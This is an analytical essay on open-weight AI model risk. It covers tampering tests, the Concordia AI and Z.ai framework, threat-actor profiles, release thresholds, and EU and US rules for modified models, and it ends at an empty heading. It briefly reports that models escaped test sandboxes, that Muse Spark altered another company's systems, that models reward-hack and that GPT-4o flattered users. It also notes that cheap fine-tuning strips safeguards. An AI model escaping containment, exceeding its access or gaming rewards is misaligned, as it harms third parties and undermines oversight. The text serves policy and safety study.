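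The table shows only what developers reported, and some may have done more. Casper and colleagues say it is not a scorecard, because they did not judge the quality of the work. The table leaves out the separate models that several companies published to screen prompts and answers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, because anyone who runs a model can switch such filters off. The selection also favours popular models over dangerous ones. A missing tampering test would matter far less for LLaDA-8B, which has eight billion weights, than for a model near the frontier.

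Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gaps: developers are not using these safeguards, they are using them without reporting it, or effective methods do not exist yet. The third is plausible for training against tampering, since TamperBench found that current defences mostly fail. It is much less plausible for tampering tests, because researchers have published software for running them and OpenAI had shown that a developer could do so before a release. Lack of incentive probably explains more. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies currently gain little from developing strong safeguards for open models, and that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of outside safety testers.

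Casper also worked on the RAND review, so the two surveys are not independent of each other.

### A framework written for open weights

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It adapts a general framework that Concordia had written with the Shanghai AI Lab. Many steps in the general framework depend on the developer being able to restrict access to the model, monitor its use, or withdraw it. Concordia and Z.ai reviewed that framework stage by stage and proposed substitutes for the steps that fail once the weights are public. The new framework covers only open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models.

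The framework keeps the general version's "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model needs stronger protection. Evaluators consider four dimensions when judging how close an open model is to these lines.

| Dimension | What evaluators consider | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and how people run the model, and who oversees it | Anyone can run the model anywhere, and nobody can track all the uses |
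| Threat source | Malicious users, faults in the model, human error | More people can modify the model, and their changes make it less predictable |
| Enabling capability | The skills that make a harm possible, especially any whose absence would prevent it | Evaluators have to count what a well-resourced group could bring out by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover, for example through computer security or checks on DNA orders | Defenders also get the model, and can adapt it without asking a company |

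A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can offset. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years if defences improve.

This rule is sensible, but evaluators will find it hard to apply. Concordia and Z.ai recommend a holistic judgement and give no units for any of the dimensions, so two careful evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. METR had a similar problem when it could not see where OpenAI had set its threshold for gpt-oss. The framework also leaves unclear whose resilience counts. It refers to the society that receives the model, but published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

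### Who might misuse the model

Concordia and Z.ai distinguish four types of actor by what they can do to a model. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agent software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

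The four types are not separate problems, because the stronger actors can publish modified versions for the weaker ones to download.

All four types describe skill with AI models, which is only part of what makes someone dangerous. A virologist who cannot fine-tune a model might count as an ordinary user, but could be a greater biological threat than a skilled developer who has never worked in a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an adversary by six separate qualities: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to specify all six before they begin an evaluation. Medical researchers similarly register their plans for analysing a trial in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the question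 to fit the result.

With only three levels for each of the six attributes, there would be 729 possible adversaries (3⁶), so a developer would have to choose a few profiles and defend the choice. But outsiders would learn more from even one precise profile than from a general statement that a model gives "novices" little help.

### The case for lower thresholds

Concordia and Z.ai argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A host can reduce some of the risk with filters and account bans, whereas an open release gives every type of actor access at once. Others can also make the model more capable after its release.

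The formula from the background section gives a rough idea of how much lower the threshold should be for open models. Suppose experts decide that society can absorb a model that does 20 of 100 harmful tasks for misusers. An open model's limit is then 20 tasks. If a host's safeguards stop three quarters of attempts, a hosted model's limit is 80, because only 20 would get through. If they stop half, its limit is 40. In general, if society can absorb *L* tasks and the host stops a share *b* of attempts, the open model's limit is *L* and the hosted model's limit is *L*/(1 − *b*).

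How much lower the threshold for open models should be therefore depends on how good the alternative host would be. Concordia and Z.ai do not give a figure, and no single figure would fit every case.

Developers could also count the same danger twice. Suppose malicious fine-tuning adds 10 tasks to what a model can do without its refusals. A developer who has tested only the model without refusals should set the limit at 10 to leave room for that gain. A developer who has already done the fine-tuning should set it at 20, because the test result includes the gain. The framework calls for both lower thresholds and worst-case tests, so evaluators need to state which version of the model a threshold applies to.

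*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against treating open weights more strictly than closed models, because fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of both. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had removed safeguards from Llama 2 and also from GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Restricting the publication of weights would therefore not fix this weakness. The paper lists other measures, including recording training runs and limiting the computing power available to unrecorded runs.

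The objection is partly right, because the hosted and open limits would be the same if a poorly supervised fine-tuning service brought *b* down to zero. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke access, which nobody can do with open weights. According to the same paper, removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Limits on computing power would have to be extremely strict to catch a training run that small.

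Microsoft's open letter warns that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a few closed providers become single points of failure. A fair threshold for a hosted model should therefore allow for the chance that someone steals its weights. After a theft, the hosted model would have the same threshold as an open one, so this is a reason to lower the threshold for poorly secured closed models, but not to raise it for open ones.

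Microsoft also argues that more people can test and strengthen open models. Concordia and Z.ai account for this by allowing developers to raise thresholds over time as the community finds threats and builds defences. These improvements would make a release safer only if they came before it, though later defences could still limit the harm from copies already in circulation.

### Three zones

After the analysis, developers place the model in one of three zones.

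| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions with the safeguards removed | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases the model in stages, limits who can use it, or hosts it while considering publication |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release |

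The green zone is strict because a developer has to be confident about modified versions as well as the model it trained. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still rely on its control of the model, but a developer that published the weights of a similarly capable model would have the same doubts without that control.

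If a yellow-zone model is tolerable only while access is limited, publishing its weights removes the reason it was tolerable. A staged release can solve this only if, between stages, tests show that the model is less dangerous than the developer feared or defenders repair the weaknesses it can exploit. Otherwise, the final stage is no safer than immediate publication would have been.

Developers have options between hosting a model and publishing it in full. A developer could let only approved users download the weights, but one of them could pass the file on. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to withhold part of the model from users. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest. This slows the model down because the two machines have to exchange data repeatedly as it writes an answer. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing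 layers, especially if only a few are missing.

Hardware locking lets a model run only on particular secure chips, which many smaller developers and users could not afford. Another method encrypts the model so that users can run it only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current versions work for models with tens of millions of weights, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. For now, developers who want to keep control of a frontier model have to host it themselves.

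### One model, hosted and then released

The framework can be applied to the invented model that can solve 40 of 100 harmful tasks without its refusals, again assuming that society can absorb 20. The developer first hosts the model without offering fine-tuning, and its safeguards stop three quarters of the attempts. The developer then considers publishing the weights.

| Actor (all numbers invented) | Tasks solved while hosted | On the day of publication | After a professional team publishes a modified version |
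|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Skilled developer | 10 | 40 | 45 |
| Professional team | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Well-resourced actor | 10 | 50 | 50 |

While the developer hosts the model, misusers can solve 10 tasks, which is within the limit. The model belongs in the yellow zone, because it stays within the limit only as long as the safeguards around it work. (A real host would probably stop fewer attempts by professional teams than by ordinary users.)

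Publishing the weights changes the deployment environment and the threat source. The framework calls for new tests when a developer changes how it releases a model, or changes the model's training data, training methods, architecture or tools, so the developer cannot reuse the result from the hosted stage. If it tested only what ordinary users could do on the first day, it would find 15 tasks and might conclude that publication was safe. The framework also requires it to consider other actors and the modified versions they could pass on. These raise the total to 45 or 50, and on these numbers the developer should not publish the weights.

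The hosted stage could still be useful. Suppose the developer gives trusted defenders early access and they fix the weaknesses behind 15 of the tasks. If a well-resourced actor could previously solve all 15, the total would fall from 50 to 35, which is still well over the limit. The developer could also train a new version without the dangerous material. Concordia and Z.ai consider this one of the most durable defences, but acknowledge that users can supply the missing information later. The developer would therefore have to test the new version with that information supplied.

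If the developer published the model anyway and then discovered its mistake, it would have few ways to respond. Concordia and Z.ai suggest that hosting companies and download sites check their users and monitor use. They also suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, which might indicate what people are doing with the open one.

Tracing the model's modified versions would help, but the methods are weak. Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning and compression can make current watermarks undetectable. With current methods, working out which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and the results would be less reliable where models had been merged.

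### Can small developers afford the tests?

No one has the resources to test every way of tampering with a model. Fine-tuning alone can vary in its data, length and many other settings, and Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows which combinations evaluators need to try.

A basic test costs far less. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack with thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The low cost makes safeguards easier to attack, but it also means that a small developer can at least try the obvious attacks on a small model. A frontier developer can afford much more, because a test on the million-dollar scale of OpenAI's hypothetical adversary would add less than 1% to the cost of training a leading model.

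Concordia and Z.ai also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level needs standard tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below that level needs only simplified tests, and the community and industry can otherwise govern themselves. Most small developers' models would fall into this last group.

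The hard case is a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. It may have spent only a few thousand dollars on a product that could be more dangerous than the original. The framework calls for such companies to have their own risk procedures but does not explain how they would pay for tests on this scale. The original developer could reduce the cost by publishing its test software and results, so the smaller company would only need to measure what had changed.

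Evaluators do not agree on how much testing is enough. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators have no established method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. Without one, they may ask for too little protection or impose an unnecessary burden. The framework sets out three levels of effort to address this question but does not show that they are the right ones.

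### When the closed frontier moves

Tying effort to the closed frontier has a more serious weakness, because the frontier keeps rising. Suppose evaluators simplify an open model's tests whenever the best closed model can solve at least 25 more tasks. If the closed model solves 40 tasks and the open one 15, simplified tests seem reasonable. A year later, the closed model solves 70 and the open one 45. The gap is still 25, so the open model gets simplified tests even though it is now far above the limit of 20.

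Concordia and Z.ai recognise that small increases can add up over successive releases, a problem that also affected OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Their red lines also stay fixed as frontier models advance, so in principle a model that crossed one would be unacceptable however far it trailed closed models.

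But the developer has to notice that the model has crossed a red line, and simplified tests may not reveal this. A better rule would consider both the model's absolute capability and its distance from the frontier, and use whichever requires more testing.

Published estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in cybersecurity range from about four to seven months, and the framework does not define how many months count as "well below". Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Knowing that a closed model could have done this several months earlier would do little to help users whose browsers were vulnerable.

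The choice of closed model for the comparison also matters. An open model could be less capable than a closed model that only vetted organisations can use, and still be the most capable model available to criminals.

### Leaving out loss of control

Concordia and Z.ai do not list loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, among the risks that open weights increase. They write that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. Loss of control remains among the red lines taken from the general framework, so developers who follow both documents still have to consider it.

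The evidence on how models behave gives this decision some support. iAfrica reports that both open and closed models were among the worst in Gray Swan's reward-hacking results. But reward hacking falls far short of escaping human control.

The argument is weaker when it comes to correcting a model that misbehaves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. A tendency to resist instructions or deceive users would be much harder to remove from an open model, even though publishing the weights would not have caused it.

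A lack of evidence that a model has acted against its user's wishes is also less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The framework's first point about misuse is that developers can no longer see what happens to a model after they publish it. They would find it just as hard to see a modified version doing this.

Concordia and Z.ai do cover part of the problem elsewhere. They warn that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training and that flaws in one popular model can spread to many products built on it. They also ask developers to disclose whether anyone monitors a model's internal reasoning, because a model might plan something harmful while its visible answers look acceptable. Including loss of control among the identified risks, with the evidence marked as weak, would be more consistent and would give developers a reason to test for it before publication, when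 they can still act on the result.

### Z.ai's part in the framework

Z.ai helped write the framework's rules, which would apply to its own models, and the framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. It says Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August 2026, eleven days before publishing the weights. That statement is evidence only of what Z.ai planned, so it doesn't establish whether the evaluations were complete or what they found.

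GLM-5.3 also fits the framework less well than the example suggests. Concordia and Z.ai call worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 contains no such test, and its documentation for the earlier GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards in Casper's survey. The framework came out after both models, so Z.ai did not break a promise. Its next frontier release will better show whether it follows its own recommendations.

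A developer's involvement also has advantages. Z.ai knows which tests a company can run under commercial pressure, and other Chinese developers may take the advice more seriously because a competitor helped write it. Some recommendations also go against Z.ai's interests. A company that wanted only to justify its releases would be unlikely to argue for lower thresholds or admit that most safeguards in published weights fail. Casper was among the outside researchers who commented on the draft, which may have helped.

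The framework's most questionable parts are those that leave decisions to the developer. It sets no numerical threshold, does not define "well below" the frontier, and lets companies weigh risks against benefits by their own risk tolerance. Özcan and colleagues call for standards with clear thresholds for open release, along with stronger safeguards and a more resilient society. Clear thresholds would give developers less room to decide that their own models had passed.

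### The policies of OpenAI, Meta and Google

Zhang describes large developers' safety policies as if-then commitments. Almost all of these policies set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model exceeds a high threshold, the company may withhold it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Nobody yet knows whether such commitments would hold under serious pressure.

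OpenAI, Meta and Google have all published model weights. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, so it assessed what others could do with the weights against the policy's threshold. Concordia and Z.ai report that Meta acknowledges in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its leading Gemini models closed. Its technical report on Gemma 3 has a few sentences about choosing training data for safety and doesn't mention tampering tests.

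Companies also change their minds about openness for commercial reasons. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss, while Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. RedMonk's industry analysis *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) found that developers generally wait longer than they used to between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards business decisions (reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*). Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. A long delay or a decision to keep a model closed is therefore weak evidence that the developer found it dangerous, unless the company also publishes its test results and the threshold it used.

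## What the law requires for open and modified models

Developers who follow a voluntary framework set their own thresholds and can change them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act also covers general-purpose models with published weights, and the obligations have applied since 2 August 2025.

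The European Commission enforces these obligations through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and border control, but not those for general-purpose models. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

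Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the 2025 cut-off, so the model does not get the extra time.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The strictest obligations apply to models with "systemic risk", the risk of serious harm across the EU from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

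Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which is usually before training is complete.

A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as such a reason. Safeguards can reduce the risk, but having them does not prove that the model poses none. The Commission's position is especially sensible for open models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

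However, the Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, and expects the level to rise as models improve. The developer of an open model several months behind the frontier could therefore argue that its model no longer qualifies, even if it is more dangerous than every model that qualified a year earlier. The Commission can reject this argument or designate the model for its impact, so the outcome depends on its discretion. The framework by Concordia and Z.ai has a similar weakness because it ties the amount of testing to the closed frontier.

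### Where the open-source exemption stops

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from three obligations. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

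The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, because publishing a model cannot replace an assessment of what people could do with it. EU lawmakers created the exemption to encourage research and innovation. They also considered that a developer who publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent, so publication can reasonably replace some paperwork.

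Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption, which requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research, or that require additional permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria, and it lets providers verify the identity of people who download the model.

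Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires very large companies to pass a security review before hosting the model, which makes it hard to say whether the licence counts as open source. Z.ai could defend the review as a safety measure, but the requirement depends on a company's size rather than on how it would use the model, so it looks more like the commercial restrictions that the Commission rejects. If GLM-5.3 poses systemic risk, Z.ai has the same obligations whether or not the licence counts as open source.

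Giving a model away or being based outside the EU does not exempt a developer from the Act. Uploading weights to a public site for download in the EU, as part of a commercial activity, counts as placing the model on the market. The developer, not the download site, is then the "provider", the party legally responsible for the model. If the developer's terms clearly exclude the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider.

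### When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it

The European Commission considers a model's life to start with its main training run and to include all later work on it by the original developer. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so on this reading the two are one model, and Z.ai's duty to assess it would continue through the additional training.

If a different company had done that training, the Commission would ask whether the training had significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission considers the company a new provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

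For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the trigger is 10²⁵. The Commission gives a formula for estimating the operations used to train some large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) weights on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million (10⁷) tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁸, operations. That is less than a millionth of the trigger, yet fine-tuning on this scale can remove a model's refusals.

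| Additional training for the example model | Operations | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00006% |
| 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.06% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ | 6% |
| 17 trillion tokens | 10²⁵ | About 100% |

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so that number cancels out of the comparison. In simple cases, a modification crosses the threshold if the new training data amounts to more than a third of the original data. O'Brien and colleagues restored some dangerous biology knowledge to models trained on 550 billion tokens by using about 300 million more, or about 0.05% of the original amount. OpenAI's hypothetical adversary for gpt-oss would also stay far below the threshold when fine-tuning a leading model, since its million-dollar budget is less than 1% of what such a model costs to train.

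Someone who modifies a model may not know or be able to estimate how much computing power its developer used. In that case, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Most fine-tuning falls below even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations. In the *s1* experiment, researchers nearly doubled a model's score in a mathematics competition by training it for 26 minutes on 16 processors. This took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.04% of the lower threshold, assuming the processor speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission uses in one of its examples.

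The test also treats ways of changing a model very differently. Giving a model better tools involves no training. Someone who trains a model to imitate a stronger one does not have to count the computing power used to train the stronger model, although Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's outputs can raise an open model's harmful capability. Merging takes very little computing power, but the Commission says that developers should count the training behind all the weights they combine. A volunteer who merges two large models might therefore exceed the threshold without training anything.

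### Why use a compute test at all

The European Commission concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it fairly easily, usually before training begins. Capability tests require expertise, and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold for becoming a provider as deliberately high so that most people can adapt models without taking on a provider's obligations. If every loss of refusals made someone a provider, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a frontier model to write poetry could unintentionally acquire the same obligations as the company that built it.

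A threshold relative to the original model treats large and small models alike. Fine-tuning on the same data takes ten times as many operations for a model with ten times as many weights, so a fixed limit would be much stricter for people who modify large models.

These are good reasons not to impose a frontier developer's obligations on everyone who fine-tunes a model, but they do not make the test a good measure of danger. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, and expects more to meet it as people spend more on modifying models. It also calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could treat a smaller but very dangerous modification as significant. This seems unlikely, because the FAQ says people become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third.

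A developer that changes a model enough to become its new provider takes on duties that depend on the original model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider only has to document its own changes and training data. If the original has systemic risk, the new provider has to notify the Commission and meet all the safety obligations, because the Commission presumes that the modified model is also among the most advanced.

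Responsibility can differ when a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service. The Commission says control of the weights may be important in deciding who has modified a model. A customer who uploads training data to OpenAI never holds the weights, so OpenAI could remain responsible for the fine-tuned model.

People below the threshold must still follow rules that depend on how they use a model. A company that fine-tunes an open model to rank job applicants may have created a high-risk system, with obligations from December 2027, however little computing power it used. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown reports that the ban covers systems built to make such material and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, and that providers had until 2 December 2026 to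 comply.

This ban addresses the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest marginal risk from open models. It applies to fine-tuned image generators of any size. But it covers AI systems, and a file of weights normally becomes part of a system only when someone builds an application around it. The ban may therefore be easier to enforce against the maker of an app than against someone who uploads a modified model.

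### What the original developer has to foresee

Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider, so the original developer keeps the main legal responsibility for assessing what modified versions could do. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

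*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to ensure that their safeguards can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model, and to test whether the safeguards do so.

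A developer that hosts its model could meet this requirement by combining refusals, filters and account checks. The developer of an open model would have to rely on safeguards in the weights, and TamperBench found that these mostly fail. The developer could still publish the model if the risk were acceptable without them. The Code therefore makes it much harder to publish a highly dangerous model than a harmless one, but it doesn't treat open weights as unacceptable in themselves.

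Signatories' capability tests must get as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could, including by fine-tuning it. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was a test of this kind. The model card for GLM-5.3 describes no similar test, so Z.ai would need other evidence that it had met this standard if the model is classed as a systemic risk under the Act.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, for capabilities the tests missed, and for people getting around the safeguards. Suppose experts set the limit at 20 harmful tasks and the model completes 18 in the developer's tests. If the developer expects better tools to add five more within a year, the model needs further protection even though it passed the test.

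The Code would partly solve the problem METR had with gpt-oss, when OpenAI did not disclose its threshold for biology. Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk and explain to the AI Office, before release, why the risk is acceptable and what would change that judgement. The AI Office sees the developer's safety framework without redactions, but the public may not, so outside researchers could still not know what thresholds a developer used.

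All signatories of the Code have to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Concordia and Z.ai did not list loss of control among the risks that open weights increase, but signatories would have to assess it whether or not publishing the weights makes it worse.

If the risk is unacceptable, the Code requires the developer to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. Withholding and restricting work before publication, but a withdrawal or recall afterwards would leave every existing copy in place. Samwald and colleagues list holding back the weights at first as one way to stage a release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3.

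After publishing a model, signatories still have to look for signs of misuse. The suggested methods include searching software repositories, known malware and public forums, and collecting reports from users. These methods can work without access to anyone's conversations, but they will miss most private use.

The Code's duty to protect weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them. It also does not apply to a closed model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but each stronger open release extends it to more capable closed models. A comparison based on general capability could also wrongly exempt a closed model that is weaker overall but better at biology.

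The European Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Anthropic among the Code's signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta, which make many of the strongest open models, are not on the list and so have not committed to the Code's detailed tests. They have the same legal obligations as signatories if their models pose systemic risk and are on the EU market, but they must demonstrate compliance in another way and may receive more requests for information.

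### The voluntary review in the United States

The US federal government has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of AI models but has published little about how it works. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the programme "apparently" excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. His article is an opinion piece and he hedges the claim, so the exclusion is less certain than the EU rules.

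MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in response to claims that developers had trained these models on the outputs of American ones. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but went too far if it led to open models being exempted from review.

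He also doubts that the programme is really voluntary, because companies that refuse to cooperate may fear export controls or some other intervention. If he is right, the exclusion gives developers of open models an advantage over their closed competitors. It could also encourage a company to publish a model's weights to avoid a review.

### The case for covering open models

MacCarthy's strongest example is Meta's Muse Spark. During cybersecurity testing, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet through an error in the test set-up and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make little sense to test version 1.2 less thoroughly just because outsiders will be able to download it. Security researchers also reported that the open model Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into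 anyone else's systems.

One objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that misusers will remove them anyway. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning, or copy a closed model's abilities into another model. This is true but does not fully answer the objection, because the host of a closed model can still apply filters and ban accounts.

The objection that safeguards can be removed applies only to tests of those safeguards. A reviewer can still measure what the model can do without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This test is more important for an open model because its safeguards are easy to remove and the reviewer can't rely on a host to limit misuse.

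Critics also argue that a government cannot enforce a ban on published weights. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this argument with those against gun control. He points out that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach the companies that run these sites and servers.

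How well a ban would work depends on the model. GLM-5.3 is so large that most people would need a hosting company to run it, and a government could make that difficult. It could do much less about a small model that runs on a laptop, or about a foreign group with its own servers. A ban would also work far better before publication, when one company holds the file, than after thousands of people have downloaded it.

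MacCarthy recommends international cooperation, especially with China, to deal with developers outside American jurisdiction. He argues that the US would have more leverage if it required safety testing before any model could be sold in the country, and that exempting open models gives up this leverage. Access to the American market would be an incentive for Z.ai or Moonshot, which sell hosted services, but a much weaker one for a developer that earns nothing from its models.

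### What the open letter opposes

More than 70 companies signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in July 2026, according to CBS News. A later copy lists more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI. The letter mainly argues against prohibition, but it also supports "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and asks the government to invest in shared testing tools. A company could therefore sign the letter and still accept a duty to test.

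The disagreement is about timing. Microsoft and the other signatories warn against premature restrictions and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". For an open model, that may be too late, because if only an actual attack counts as a demonstrated harm, a regulator could act only after the weights had spread. But if results from a controlled test also count, the signatories and MacCarthy disagree much less than they seem to.

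Anthropic did not sign the letter and says it has never sought a ban on open weights. CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Guillaume Princen, the company's head of international business, went further, saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews.

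Princen's claim holds when the choice is between publishing a model and hosting the same model behind working safeguards, but not for every pairing of an open model with a closed one. A small open model that cannot help with an attack poses less risk than a powerful hosted model with weak filters. In the same article, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that both kinds of model have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see. That is a good argument for openness in software that users update regularly, but releasing a corrected model does not replace the copies that misusers have kept.

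### A duty to evaluate and a ban on release

People often discuss testing and prohibition together, although a government could require one without the other.

| Rule or position | Testing open models before release | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules | Required if the model poses systemic risk | The Commission can demand risk-reducing measures or a recall |
| US federal review, August 2026 | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |
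| MacCarthy | Should be mandatory | Yes, if the model fails |
| The open letter | Supports testing but does not ask for a legal duty | Opposes prohibiting open weights |
| Anthropic | Supports government testing | Has not sought a general ban on open weights |

The invented model from the earlier examples can solve 40 of 100 harmful tasks without its refusals and 45 after a professional team has improved it, while society can absorb the risk from a model that solves up to 20. A duty to evaluate would require the developer to find out that the model can solve 45, but the developer could still publish the weights unless the law also set a limit. A ban on all open weights would prevent the developer from publishing this model, but would also prevent another developer from publishing one that solves only 10 tasks even after the same treatment.

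A duty to evaluate a model is useful even without a power to stop its release. Defenders could learn which weaknesses to fix, hosting companies could decide whether to offer the model, and the developer could not later claim that nobody knew about the danger. But an evaluation alone does not keep the model from anyone, so MacCarthy is right that mandatory reviews need some consequence for models that fail, though this could be a delay or a restriction to hosted access.

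### How much testing EU law can require

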